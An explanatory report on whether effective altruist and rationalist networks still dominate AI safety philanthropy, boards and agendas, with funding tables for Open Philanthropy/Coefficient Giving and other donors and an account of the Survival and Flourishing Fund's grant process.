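# Do effective altruist and rationalist networks still control AI safety's money, boards and agendas?

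## What is the founding network, and what would count as control?

AI safety is the field that studies how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do severe harm, including human extinction, and how to prevent it. Two overlapping movements built the field. The rationalist community formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and the web forum LessWrong. Effective altruism (EA) tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and came to see reducing the risks from AI as one of them. "Founding network" here means the people, donors and organisations from those two movements that built AI safety before about 2020, and anyone whose career since then has been mainly with them.

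People disagree about whether this network still controls the field. Orlowski (2026), in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, calls EA a "radical utilitarian movement that's shaping our perceptions of AI", and officials in the second Trump administration have made a similar charge. People inside the field more often answer that the ties are left over from a time when hardly anyone else worked on the subject, and that governments, companies and mainstream academics have since started working on it too.

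### The founding circles to 2017

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to bring about powerful AI sooner. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history of the field's donors and organisations, dates the institute's change of direction to 2005, after staff had concluded that a machine far more intelligent than people might harm or even exterminate humanity. A small group of private donors, led by the investor Peter Thiel, funded the institute. The people warning about the technology knew the people building it from the start. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and Thiel became that company's first investor.

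The other early centre was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded to study large questions about humanity's prospects. Campos and Schiff date its founding to 2003, but *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), written by someone who worked there, gives 2005. FHI began with three salaried researchers besides the director, and much of its early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. In November 2006 it helped start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, which later led to LessWrong. In the same years Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning, and the rationalist community grew up around them. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential). Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller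 in 2014.

Effective altruism got its name later than either institute. Seventeen people involved in founding an Oxford charity chose the name by vote on 3 December 2011, according to William MacAskill's essay *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, and the charity became the Centre for Effective Altruism. Toby Ord, who with MacAskill was one of the movement's two main originators, was also a researcher at FHI. Sandberg describes "substantial cross-pollination" between the movement and FHI, in which effective altruists took up existential risk and FHI adopted their habit of choosing research topics by asking what would otherwise go undone. In California, Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute from 2011 to 2015 and, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, improved its relations with the new movement. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence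 Research Institute (MIRI), after its 2012 summit.

Campos and Schiff describe a succession of cultures, each absorbing much of the one before. Transhumanism, the view that people should welcome a "post-human" future, came first. Much of it became rationalism in the late 2000s and early 2010s, with a taste for uncomfortable conclusions and for settling moral questions by calculation. EA then increasingly influenced the rationalists and, in Campos and Schiff's judgement, became influential and "even dominant" among funders of work on AI risk. Other scholars have criticised AI safety as a "near-monoculture", which Campos and Schiff attribute partly to rationalist culture.

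Their chapter is most useful on 2015 and 2016, when power shifted within the network. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and helped found OpenAI. Influence then moved away from MIRI and towards people with EA ties. Campos and Schiff single out the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky. These newcomers thought the technical problem was less hopeless than MIRI did. They expected AI to improve gradually, which would leave time to learn by experiment, and they wanted to work closely with the companies. MIRI lost much of its influence to other members of the same network, so its decline doesn't show that the founding network has lost control.

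Karnofsky mattered because he ran Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that spends mostly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and that has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025. He had met the argument about AI risk in 2007 and doubted it, chiefly because so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, attributes his change of mind to getting to know AI researchers better, watching how they received *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports of a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico. He had also come to think that no academic field held the relevant expertise. By then he identified as a member of the EA community and called it the closest thing his organisation had to a "peer group". He wrote that his change of mind was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision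 to take up the work. The network's ideas persuaded the funder before his organisation's money enlarged the network, though critics often assume the reverse.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his May 2016 case for making AI risk a priority, Karnofsky listed among his reservations that he and his colleagues might be in an "echo chamber", with the EA community and their closest technical advisers reinforcing their views. As a partial remedy, they asked 35 AI researchers with whom they had no strong relationship for a conversation, and 25 agreed. Most seemed broadly supportive, but a few prominent people whom Karnofsky suspected of being strong sceptics declined to talk, so the sample probably overstated support for the plan. Within a few years, Open Philanthropy was the field's main grantmaker.

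### Who counts as a member

No one keeps a list of the network's members, so any claim about its share of boards, jobs or money depends on a rule for deciding who belongs. Researchers and journalists use three such rules.

Self-identification means asking people whether they consider themselves part of the network, or finding where they have said so. It lets people define themselves, and in 2016 it would have classified Karnofsky correctly. It has worked less well since Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, went to prison for fraud, because people now have a reason to avoid the label. Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer in 2025 that she did not identify with the terminology of effective altruism. She is married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic's technical staff that January (Fortune, 2025). Her answer may be sincere, but a survey that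 relied on such answers would miss many connections of this kind.

Past employment is easier to check, because people publish their CVs. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy in 2016, had previously worked at both FHI and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI, so he clearly counts as part of the network under this rule. The rule's weakness is that someone who left an EA organisation ten years ago after a quarrel counts the same as someone who left last month on good terms.

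Critics favour funding received as the test of membership because large grantmakers publish their grants, but it can give odd results. Sandberg records that between 2005 and 2016 FHI got 60% of its money from a research school at Oxford, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy became its most important funder only with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Classifying organisations strictly by main funder would therefore exclude FHI from the founding network during the years when it did most to create that network.

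LawZero shows how differently the rules can classify a single organisation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, launched the Montréal nonprofit in June 2025 to develop AI systems that have no goals of their own. Its launch announcement named five early donors: the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The first three belong to the founding network, and the news site The Decoder described many of the backers as part of the EA movement. Judged by its donors, LawZero looks like one of the network's projects.

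Coded by its directors' careers, however, LawZero falls outside the network. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, lists four board members: Maria Eitel, the chair, who founded the Nike Foundation; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; and Bengio. All four made their names outside the network, and Bengio was a leading scientist long before he took an interest in catastrophic risk. By the time of that article, the Gates Foundation had also become a donor. Coding LawZero by self-identification would require asking the four directors.

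Both codings are accurate about what they count. The donor list shows who could hurt LawZero by leaving, and the board list shows who could refuse a donor's request. The mistake is to use one as a substitute for the other. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers suggest that EA may have influenced how a survey of AI experts framed its questions about existential risk, because AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, had taken money from Effective Altruism Funds and other EA backers. They could be right, but the funding shows only a possible motive. Testing the claim would require rewording the questions and seeing whether the answers change.

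### Why an old tie proves little

In December 2023 a reporter for the technology outlet VentureBeat went back over an article on AI security and found EA connections almost everywhere in it. Sella Nevo, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, had a profile on an EA website. Anthropic's head of information security had spoken at an EA-funded event and ran a book club for "EA-aligned" security staff. Nevo replied that this should surprise no one, because until recently the EA community had been one of the main groups working on AI safety, and anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with it in some way.

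Nevo had an interest in the matter, since Open Philanthropy helped fund his research centre, but his point is sound and older evidence supports it. Karnofsky observed in 2016 that most organisations focused on reducing AI risk had connections to the EA community. This creates a base-rate problem, because a tie is evidence that someone acts for the network only if people who do so have it much more often than people who do not.

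A past tie to the network can be much stronger evidence that someone acts with it today if they entered the field in 2025 than if they entered in 2012. Some invented figures show the size of the difference. Suppose that 95% of veterans who still act with the network have a past tie to it, and that 80% of veterans who act independently have one too. Finding a tie then multiplies the odds that a veteran acts with the network by 95/80, or about 1.2, which raises a 50% probability only to 54%. Finding no tie is stronger evidence, because it divides the odds by four (5/20) and lowers the probability from 50% to 20%. Now take people who entered the field in 2025 from, say, a national standards laboratory, and suppose that 95% of those who act with the network have a tie but only 10% of the independent ones do. Finding a tie then multiplies the odds by 9.5 and raises a 50% probability to about 90%.

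This argument explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. If nearly everyone with experience came through one community, then that community controlled who entered the field at the time, and the people it let in are now senior. Newcomers are better evidence of whether the field has since opened up. If it has, the share of recent hires, grantees and directors with ties to the community should be falling, however many senior people have them.

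### Four things people call control

Writers who say that the founding network "controls" AI safety may mean that it pays for the work, that it picks the people in charge, that it decides which problems matter, or only that the ideas came from it. FHI's last years show that the first two can be separate. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but much of it went unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to hire and later imposed a hiring freeze. From 2020 the faculty also barred the institute from raising new funds, and in late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who gives the institute's side of the story, blames bureaucracy. Even allowing for that, the network could fund FHI but not appoint its staff, and the faculty's control over appointments decided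 the outcome.

Control over funding has two parts, owning the money and choosing who gets it. Musk supplied most of the money for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants programme and Open Philanthropy added to it, but a panel of expert reviewers selected the winners. Karnofsky wrote that his organisation would not have contributed if its own nontechnical staff had been making the selections. A donor who belongs to the network can leave the choice to people outside it, and a new donor with no history in EA may hand the choice to the same few advisers that other donors use.

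Setting the agenda means deciding which problems researchers, companies and officials treat as important. One way to do this is with money. Sandberg recalls that in FHI's early years staff sometimes had to work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills", and that with Open Philanthropy's support they felt free to follow their own priorities. Another way is persuasion, and Karnofsky's conversion is the best example. An outside observer can mistake agreement for influence. Bengio and MIRI both worry about AI systems escaping human control, but Goldman says Bengio's alarm grew after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and Bengio himself connects it with wondering whether his children would have a future. Observers can see the network's power over the agenda when it changes its position and people who do not need its money do the same.

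Intellectual ancestry is the weakest of the four. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lists effective altruism, AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and AI governance in its closing statement among the ideas it helped to start. Campos and Schiff add that researchers still use terms that MIRI and FHI promoted, such as "corrigibility", which means an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. These ideas and terms have outlasted FHI, which has closed and can no longer fund, appoint or persuade anyone.

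The table lists what to look for in each case. "Persistence" means the founding network has kept the power in question. "Pluralization" means decision-making has spread lastingly to people and institutions that do not depend on the network for money, careers or approval.

| Kind of influence | What would show persistence | What would show pluralization |
|---|---|---|
| Power to fund | The network's donors supply most of the money or its grantmakers choose most of the recipients, and groups they turn down shrink or close | Groups they turn down raise similar sums from donors who have their own staff and advisers |
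| Power to appoint | Members hold the seats that can dismiss a chief executive, sit on several boards at once, and pick their own successors | Outsiders hold a majority of those seats and have used it against the network's wishes |
| Power to set the agenda | Researchers and officials with independent money take up the problems the network ranks first, and switch when it switches | Problems that outsiders raised first attract people and money, and the network's own organisations follow |
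| Intellectual ancestry | Current work cites the founders and keeps their concepts in roughly their original sense | Users redefine the concepts, or drop them, without regard to what the founders think |

An organisation's results can differ from row to row, as LawZero's may. Ancestry, the bottom row, counts towards control only when it comes with one of the other three powers, because an organisation can have that ancestry even if the network no longer has any power over it.

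## What share of AI safety philanthropy comes from Open Philanthropy, and how has it changed?

Funding is the best documented of the four kinds of influence, because large foundations publish most of their grants. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave about 72% of the AI safety money that the main philanthropic funders report for 2025. If those funders keep to their plans for 2026, its share will drop to about 54%, even though its own giving will more than double. Both percentages depend on what else one counts as AI safety money, and the second also depends on plans that outsiders can't yet check.

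### From the first grants to 2024

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. One of its earliest grants was $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute that August, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. The field was still tiny. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) collects the early estimates. The Centre for Effective Altruism put total spending in 2017 at about $9 million, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours put EA spending alone at about $40 million in 2019. Ord's estimate for 2020 ranged from $10 million to $50 million, so even people at the centre of the field were unsure of the total.

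McAleese also counted the grants directly, and updated the count in January 2025. By then Open Philanthropy had given about $2.8 billion to all causes, including about $336 million (12%) for AI safety. Half of the AI safety grants were below $257,000, but the average was $1.67 million, so a small number of large grants make up most of the money. Some large grants cover several years, so one year's total is a poor guide to the next. For example, an $11 million grant to CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley, was meant to last five years from 2021. McAleese found that Open Philanthropy gave $46 million to AI safety in 2023, probably more than any other funder.

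For part of 2022, the FTX Future Fund rivaled Open Philanthropy as a funder of AI safety. The fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, opened in February. McAleese estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety by the start of August, including $5 million to the nonprofit Ought for a research tool and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell for work on alignment theory. At that pace it would have given over $60 million in a full year, more than Open Philanthropy gave in 2023. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund shut. Bankruptcy rules forced many recipients to return donations dated after 11 August, so McAleese leaves out everything after 1 August. He warns that even the $32 million may include grants the fund promised but never paid.

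*Observations on the Funding Landscape of EA and AI Safety* (2023) puts the loss at several hundred million dollars a year in expected funding across all the causes that effective altruists support. A reader commenting on *Historical EA Funding Data* (2025) calculated that grants for long-term and existential-risk causes fell 13% between 2022 and 2024. Open Philanthropy's own technical AI safety grants fell further. *Brief Analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) found that they had dropped by about 80% since 2022, excluding grants for evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do.

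If the Future Fund had survived, Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety philanthropy would have been much smaller, but the second major donor would also have been an effective altruist. A decline in one grantmaker's share may therefore not reduce the share that comes from the field's founding network.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports the organisation's own figures for later years: $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and a total on track to pass $1 billion for 2026. The 2024 figure is not comparable with McAleese's $46 million for 2023, and the near-quadrupling they imply is almost certainly wrong. The $168 million would be half of everything McAleese found for the organisation's whole history, including 2024. McAleese counted grants in the public database for research on risks from advanced AI, while the organisation counts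 its commitments to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which covers training courses, fellowships and the like. The trend is reliable only from 2024. Giving doubled in 2025 and is on track to nearly triple in 2026.

(A second trap is that $46 million turns up twice. It is McAleese's figure for all AI safety grants in 2023, and it is also the figure for technical grants alone in 2024 in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which reports a rise to $157 million in 2025.)

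AI's share of the organisation's giving has also grown. It was 12% up to 2024 and about a third in 2025. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organisation is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. If it does, AI's share will be about half.

### What belongs in the denominator

Estimates of Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding range from about a third to over 70%. They differ more on total AI safety funding than on how much Open Philanthropy gave, and McAleese's figures for 2023 show how much the choice of total can change the share.

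Open Philanthropy gave $46 million, which was 57% of the total from the three main grantmakers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller EA fund, gave about $4.3 million. Open Philanthropy's share is smaller if research inside companies is included. McAleese estimated spending on that research by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary and doubling the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. The estimate for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller firm called Conjecture was $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, and it relies on guesses such as 10 to 40 safety staff at Anthropic. Including this research and $11 million for academic research lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 37%. Two $10 million grant programmes that AI companies announced late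 in 2023 lower it to 32%. The British government also announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, and if all of that counts, the share is about 17%.

Which of these percentages to use depends on the question. Philanthropy is the right denominator for measuring the power to fund, because a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has turned down can't draw on Anthropic's research budget instead. Company and government spending matter more for who sets the research agenda, because a scientist on a company salary doesn't need a grant.

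Even within philanthropy, the total is hard to measure, partly because many grants never become public. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of the field's funders from a platform that also makes grants, includes three large Coefficient Giving grants that are missing from the organisation's own database. One is Coefficient Giving's largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation, Resolution. In the bulletin's latest count, the database listed about $287 million of AI-related grants for 2026, but Coefficient Giving reports committing $352 million in August alone. A share calculated from the database would therefore be far too low.

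Manifund has also built a database called Trace to include funding that such lists miss. *Announcing Trace* (2026) reported that in August the database covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from more than 700 funders since 2003, and by November the total had reached $3.5 billion. Trace provides a broader denominator, but Manifund says that AI software assigned most of the cause labels and that the totals for funders who publish nothing are guesses.

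Regranting causes the opposite problem, because the same dollar can be counted twice. Open Philanthropy paid $5 million of a $20 million safety programme at the National Science Foundation, which looks like government money. It also supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022, and McAleese subtracted its grants to the fund before adding the two funders' totals together. Manifund makes no such subtraction and warns that some rows overlap. For instance, Coefficient Giving gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot's own grants have a separate row. This double counting makes the total too large and Coefficient Giving's share too small, but not by much. Removing BlueDot's row changes the 2026 share by about a third of a percentage point.

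### The shares for 2025 and 2026

The bulletin of 1 November 2026 has the fullest recent figures. It covers thirteen funders, and leaves out governments and the companies' own research.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Expected 2026, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy (donor adviser) | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
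| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation (pooled fund) | no figure | n/a | 100 | 5.4% |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons (new grant platform) | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (German foundation) | no figure | n/a | 10 | 0.5% |
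| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | 566.2 | 100% | 1,852 | 100% |

Funding from Coefficient Giving grows by a factor of about 2.4 between the two years, while funding from everyone else grows by a factor of 5.4, from $157 million to $852 million. Five rows that show nothing for 2025 account for $416 million of the increase from other funders.

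The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures the concentration of a list like this by adding up the squares of each funder's percentage share. A single funder with all the money scores 10,000, and ten equal funders score 1,000. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's share contributes about 5,200 points and all the others together add about 190, for a total of roughly 5,400. In 2026, it contributes about 2,900 and the others about 380, for a total of roughly 3,300. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score, which is 1.8 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026. Funding is meaningfully less concentrated in 2026, but a field with the equivalent of three funders is still very concentrated. The index adds little information here beyond Coefficient Giving's share, which accounts for nearly all of the score.

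The 2025 figure is fairly robust. Manifund reached $409 million by adding two of Coefficient Giving's public funds, $324.3 million from the fund for AI and $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Some of the second fund may not be for AI, but excluding all of it lowers the share only to 67%. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million gives 69%. That figure may leave out AI policy, since its description mentions only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient Giving's job notice *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026) says that its governance team moved over $140 million in 2025. If none of that is in the $351 million, the share rises to about 76%.

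The other funders' total is less certain. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that the $9 billion to $15 billion philanthropists gave to climate work in 2023 was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which the organisation's $168 million would be 22% to 37%. But Todd's *It Looks Like There Are Some Good Funding Opportunities in AI Safety Right Now* (2024) put Good Ventures' share of philanthropic funding above 50%. Todd had just helped SFF choose its grants and was in a good position to know. If $168 million was more than half, philanthropic funding for AI safety totalled less than $336 million.

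These estimates can't both be right unless they count different things. The climate comparison implies that other philanthropists gave at least $282 million in 2024, but Manifund finds only $157 million from them a year later, when more of them were active. The comparison is most likely too rough, since it applies a rounded ratio to a wide range. Manifund's list may also miss a good deal of private giving. If the others did give $282 million in 2025, Coefficient Giving still gave more than half the total (59%).

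### How firm is the fall to 54%?

The 2026 column consists largely of plans, the biggest of which is Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. Manifund's profile of the organisation describes this as money for catastrophic risks, and the job notice expected around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. If $300 million went to biosecurity and only $700 million to AI, the share would be 45%. That now looks too low. The bulletin's number comes from *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026). Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance, wrote in May that Good Ventures alone would supply about $1 billion in AI grants. In September Coefficient Giving reported the $1 billion separately from its biosecurity grants, which came to more than $150 million so far. Biosecurity was never likely to take $300 million, as Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals: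 Biosecurity* gave the team's expectation for the year as over $100 million. Subtracting the full $150 million from the $1 billion leaves a share of 50%, and the September wording suggests that nothing needs to be subtracted.

The other funders' plans are less certain, and if they fall through, Coefficient Giving's share goes up. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list of them by November. The $250 million in the table is Manifund's estimate. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million, and not all of its causes concern AI. Astralis had raised about $60 million of its $100 million by August. If the OpenAI Foundation pays out only the $130 million, Astralis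 stops at $60 million, and Longview and Macroscopic give the same amounts as in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share rises to 67% and most of the apparent spread of funding disappears.

| Assumption about 2026 | Coefficient Giving's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| The bulletin's figures as they stand | 54% | 3,297 |
| $700 million of the $1 billion is for AI | 45% | 2,578 |
| $850 million of the $1 billion is for AI | 50% | 2,946 |
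| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing | 62% | 4,163 |
| Four other funders fall short, as described above | 67% | 4,705 |

The OpenAI Foundation lowered Open Philanthropy's share more than any other new funder did. Without its row in the table, the share would be 62%, so it accounts for nearly half of the fall from 72%. The foundation had yet to publish a list of its AI grants.

In the March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because staff would spend time setting up new organisations that could absorb money later. Six months later, it was on course to reach almost three times the 2025 total. Part of the increase comes from counting multi-year grants in full in 2026, including $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, and more than $70 million over two years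 for the research group Redwood Research. Counting only the first year of those two grants would lower the 2026 total by about $80 million and reduce Coefficient Giving's share to 52%.

This puts Open Philanthropy's 2026 share somewhere between a half and two thirds. The share is likely to fall from its 2025 level because so many funders are growing at once, but the size of the fall won't be clear until they publish what they actually gave.

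### The new name and other donors' money

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, mainly because it wanted more donors, but also because people kept confusing it with better-known organisations. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director writes that for most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and that many outsiders thought the two were the same. At the same time, it turned each of its programmes, including the one for AI, into a fund that other donors could join.

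Money from those other donors passed $100 million in 2024, according to the announcement by Coefficient Giving (2025), and $200 million in 2025, when the organisation directed over $1 billion in all. Up to a fifth of that year's money therefore came from donors other than Good Ventures. But these totals cover every cause, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of the outside money in those two years went to global health. The two largest shared funds that the organisation describes address lead poisoning and economic growth.

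The effect on AI safety in 2025 was probably small. If a quarter of the $200 million, or $50 million, went to AI and is included in the $409 million, Good Ventures would have provided 63% of the field's philanthropic money rather than 72%, though Coefficient Giving would still have chosen the recipients of 72%.

As outside money grows, the donor's share and the grantmaker's share can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a new donor added $100 million to the 2026 total on Coefficient Giving's advice. If the original $1 billion all came from Good Ventures, its share as a donor would fall from 54% to 51%, while the share that Coefficient Giving steers would rise to 56%. People could cite the first number as evidence that funding is spreading or the second as evidence of a monopoly, but the second matters more to a group looking for a grant.

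Nobody outside the organisation can measure that second share properly. In AI safety it usually advises donors one at a time instead of pooling their money, because policy groups benefit from funders who visibly share their country or their politics. These gifts can be made in the donor's own name, with no public record of who recommended them. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving was advising over 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. In May 2026 Muehlhauser wrote of "dozens" of AI safety funders, some with billions to give, whose grants would add to the $1 billion from Good Ventures. The 54% figure includes their money only where it already appears in another funder's row.

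Moskovitz has also begun giving through other grantmakers. He is funding $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and the launch plan for Lightcone Commons had him giving about $5 million to its first round. Counting both sums raises his and Tuna's share of the 2026 total to about 56%, but part-time evaluators recruited by the two platforms advise on that $34 million.

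## Are the newer funders independent of the founding network?

Most of the newer funders are not independent of the founding network. Excluding Coefficient Giving, funders from that network gave 94% of the money in Manifund's table in 2025 and will give 67% in 2026. These figures assume that the only outsiders in the table are the OpenAI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the GTR AI Safety Fund. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for the whole drop. Without it, the 2026 figure would be 95%.

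Those percentages depend on whether one classifies funders by whose money they spend, who picks their grants, or where those people made their careers. A funder can look independent by one of these criteria but not by another.

### Outside money, inside advice

The GTR AI Safety Fund has the clearest claim to independence. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, founded its parent foundation in Berlin in 2023 with his sister Lisa, who manages it. In September 2026 he committed €50 million over three to seven years. The foundation lists four people, two of them the Beckers, and takes applications from anyone. GTR could refuse something the network wants, but it shares some of the network's priorities, including loss of control over AI and international agreements. So far it has also backed at least one of the same organisations, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.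 Manifund (2026) reports that Apollo received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF in its first months.

Schmidt Sciences distributes money from Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2025 it gave about $10 million to 27 AI safety projects, most of them academic. Two of the five members of its safety programme's advisory board come from other funders in Manifund's table. Ajeya Cotra used to direct AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, and JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools several donors' money for urgent grants. The other three, including the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, have no such role. Schmidt Sciences still counts as an outsider, because two advisers out of five can't direct a foundation's money, but people from the network do advise it.

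Longview Philanthropy has been part of the effective altruism movement since the barrister Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018. Its advice on AI comes from its own team of about ten, so it belongs with the network on the second and third counts. Outsiders can't judge the first, because Longview mostly advises wealthy people on their giving and doesn't publish who they are or what each one gives.

Macroscopic gives applicants a second opinion, but from inside the same movement. Jonas Vollmer, one of its four founders, used to run EA Funds, a set of grant funds that began at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Macroscopic has its own priorities, with a particular interest in the welfare of AI systems and in cooperation between them. It finds most of its grantees through its own research and doesn't reply to most proposals.

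Astralis is the hardest to classify. It pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, says that no single donor dominates, and refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. Few funders in the field have stricter rules about donors. Its grantmaking looks less independent of the founding network. Lowe Lundin, who led its AI grantmaking, now heads a fund at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) is a call for proposals worth about $10 million, run with Macroscopic. Two of the three Astralis grantees that Manifund names, the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute, also appear on SFF's list for 2025.

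### How SFF turns evaluators' opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has distributed Jaan Tallinn's money since 2019. It gave away about $2 million in its first round and about $19 million in 2021, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Its main round for 2026 recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. SFF has no permanent grantmakers for these rounds. Part-time evaluators called Recommenders state their views, and software turns those views into grants through the "S-process" (S for simulation). The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and its 2023 counterpart describe the mechanics.

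1. An applicant normally needs a small, fast "Speculation Grant" first. About 40 people can approve one, and Tallinn or an SFF adviser chose each of them.
2. Every evaluator states how valuable the first dollars to each application would be, and how quickly the value falls as the grant grows. Economists call this a marginal utility function.
3. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their numbers.
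4. The funder draws the same kind of curve for the evaluators, showing how valuable it would be to let each of them direct the first slice of money, then the next.
5. The software goes round the evaluators in turn. Each one gives the next slice to whichever application that evaluator now values most.
6. The funder looks at the result, tries other weights if need be, and makes final adjustments.

An invented example shows what is unusual about this. Suppose a funder lets Ann direct $200,000 and Ben $100,000. Ann scores the first $100,000 for project X at 10 and the second at 4. For project Y, her scores are 6 and 2. Ben thinks X is worthless and gives Y a 9. Ann goes first and funds X, then Ben funds Y. Both projects now have their first $100,000, so on her second turn Ann compares her scores for the second, which are 4 for X and 2 for Y, and funds X again. X ends up with $200,000 even though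 one of the two panelists thought it worthless.

So one convinced evaluator is enough, provided that the funder trusts that evaluator. MIRI's 2025 grant is a real example. SFF recommended $1.607 million for it, and $1.561 million of that came from the three evaluators on what SFF calls its Freedom Track, which looks for ways to avoid concentrations of authority. The six evaluators on the Main Track contributed $46,000. (Two of those six, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, run MIRI.)

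For the same reason, a list of evaluators is a poor guide to who has influence, because the funder's weights matter more. The 2025 panel included outsiders. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman, the three evaluators on the Fairness Track, work mainly on AI ethics, policy and explanation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had expected the Fairness and Freedom tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each. The Fairness evaluators directed $1.8 million (5% of the total) and the Freedom evaluators $13.99 million (41%). The Freedom evaluators included Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read rationalist writer on AI, whom SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) also lists in that role. In 2026 the Fairness Track's share rose to 13% ($8.02 million), but the Freedom Track's rose to about half ($31.22 million).

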